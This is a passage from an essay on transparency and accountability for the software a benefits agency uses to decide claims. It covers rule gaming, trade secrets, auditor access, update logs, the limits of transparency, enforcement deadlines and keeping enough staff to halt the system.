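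Agencies commonly object that people who know the rules will game them. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming narrowly, as behaviour that wins people favourable decisions they should not get. Under this definition, a claimant who sees the €1,300 limit and works fewer hours is not gaming the rules, because she does qualify. A claimant who uses the published rules to correct the agency's mistake is not gaming them either.

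They argue that accurate rules are usually hard to game, and that very inaccurate ones are not worth protecting. The difficult cases are those in between. Suppose the agency checks for fraud whenever a claimant declares more than €400 in cash earnings. If it publishes the figure, some people will declare €399. It could instead publish that it checks cash earnings, how many checks find fraud, and how these results differ between groups, and give the €400 figure only to the auditor.

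Some of their inferences need caution. They are suspicious of an agency that often errs in people's favour but cites gaming as a reason for secrecy, since it seems not to mind wrongful payments. But those payments could also result from existing gaming. They also maintain that error profiles and outcomes by group raise no legitimate gaming concerns. This is right for broad groups, but a table showing that the agency misses most false claims from one trade in one city would help fraudsters. The detail should go to the auditor, as it does for small groups.

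A supplier may also object that the information is a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg point out that secrecy matters less where there is no competitive market, as with some government software, and that a supplier can disclose test results and data sources without revealing its code. The agency can avoid much of this dispute by putting reporting duties in the purchase contract.

Some secrecy is justified. The Dutch justice minister said full publication could, in exceptional cases, undermine criminal investigations. However, Busuioc and her co-authors warn that giving information only to selected insiders can remove whole areas from public oversight. Parliament could require the auditor to publish how many entries she has agreed to keep secret and the reason for each. It could also make each permission expire after two years unless she renews it.

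The same warning applies to the published part of the log. If officials are allowed to describe an update in their own words, they can write "improved accuracy for non-standard earners" when they have tightened the test for self-employed people. The log should therefore contain the old rule, the new rule and the change in results on the auditor's 1,000 claims. This raw information is harder for most citizens to read, but journalists, lawyers and charities can interpret it for them and check the agency's own interpretation.

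### Figures that nobody acts on

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make the best-known case against relying on transparency. They question the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to govern it. Transparency can be useless if nobody has the power to respond, it can expose vulnerable people, and an organisation can publish so much that the important facts are hard to find. A snapshot of the code goes out of date when the system changes. They recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions it connects, as well as inside it.

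The agency's reporting duty answers some of these objections because it consists of a few fixed tables, tracks versions and dependencies, and mostly concerns results and people rather than code. It does not answer the objection about power. The Australian department continued income averaging even though it knew that tribunal members had questioned the practice in hundreds of decisions. Publishing that number might have embarrassed the department, but a government that believed voters approved of the scheme could have tolerated the embarrassment.

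Busuioc and her co-authors answer such objections by arguing that transparency is only the first step. If parliament receives accurate information and does nothing, the institutions that should hold the agency to account have failed, and less information would not help them. This is a fair defence of disclosure, but it also implies that a reporting duty is incomplete unless it says who must respond.

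Each trigger should therefore start a process that the agency cannot stop. The agency would have 30 days to explain the figure in public. If the auditor found the explanation inadequate, she could inspect the files and the software, and a parliamentary committee would have to hold a hearing within three months. If she found a fault, the agency would have to search for everyone the fault had affected and decide their claims again. Claimants' organisations should be able to ask a court to enforce the deadlines, in case the auditor and the committee are both unwilling to confront the minister.

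The last resort is to ban the software. Cofone and Strandburg suggest policymakers might ban continued use of an algorithm whose user has no information about its error profile. A complete ban at a benefits agency could leave families without money while officials caught up on claims. It would be safer to let the software keep approving claims but not refuse any, and have a person decide each claim it would have turned down.

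Officials would then have to decide about 385 claims a week. At two hours each, this would take 20 or 21 full-time officials who can assess a claim without the software. An agency that no longer employs such officials cannot carry out an order to halt the system, even if the statute clearly names who may give it. Parliament should ask the agency to state how many it employs in the annual report on halting the system, and the auditor should give some of them a real claim to decide.
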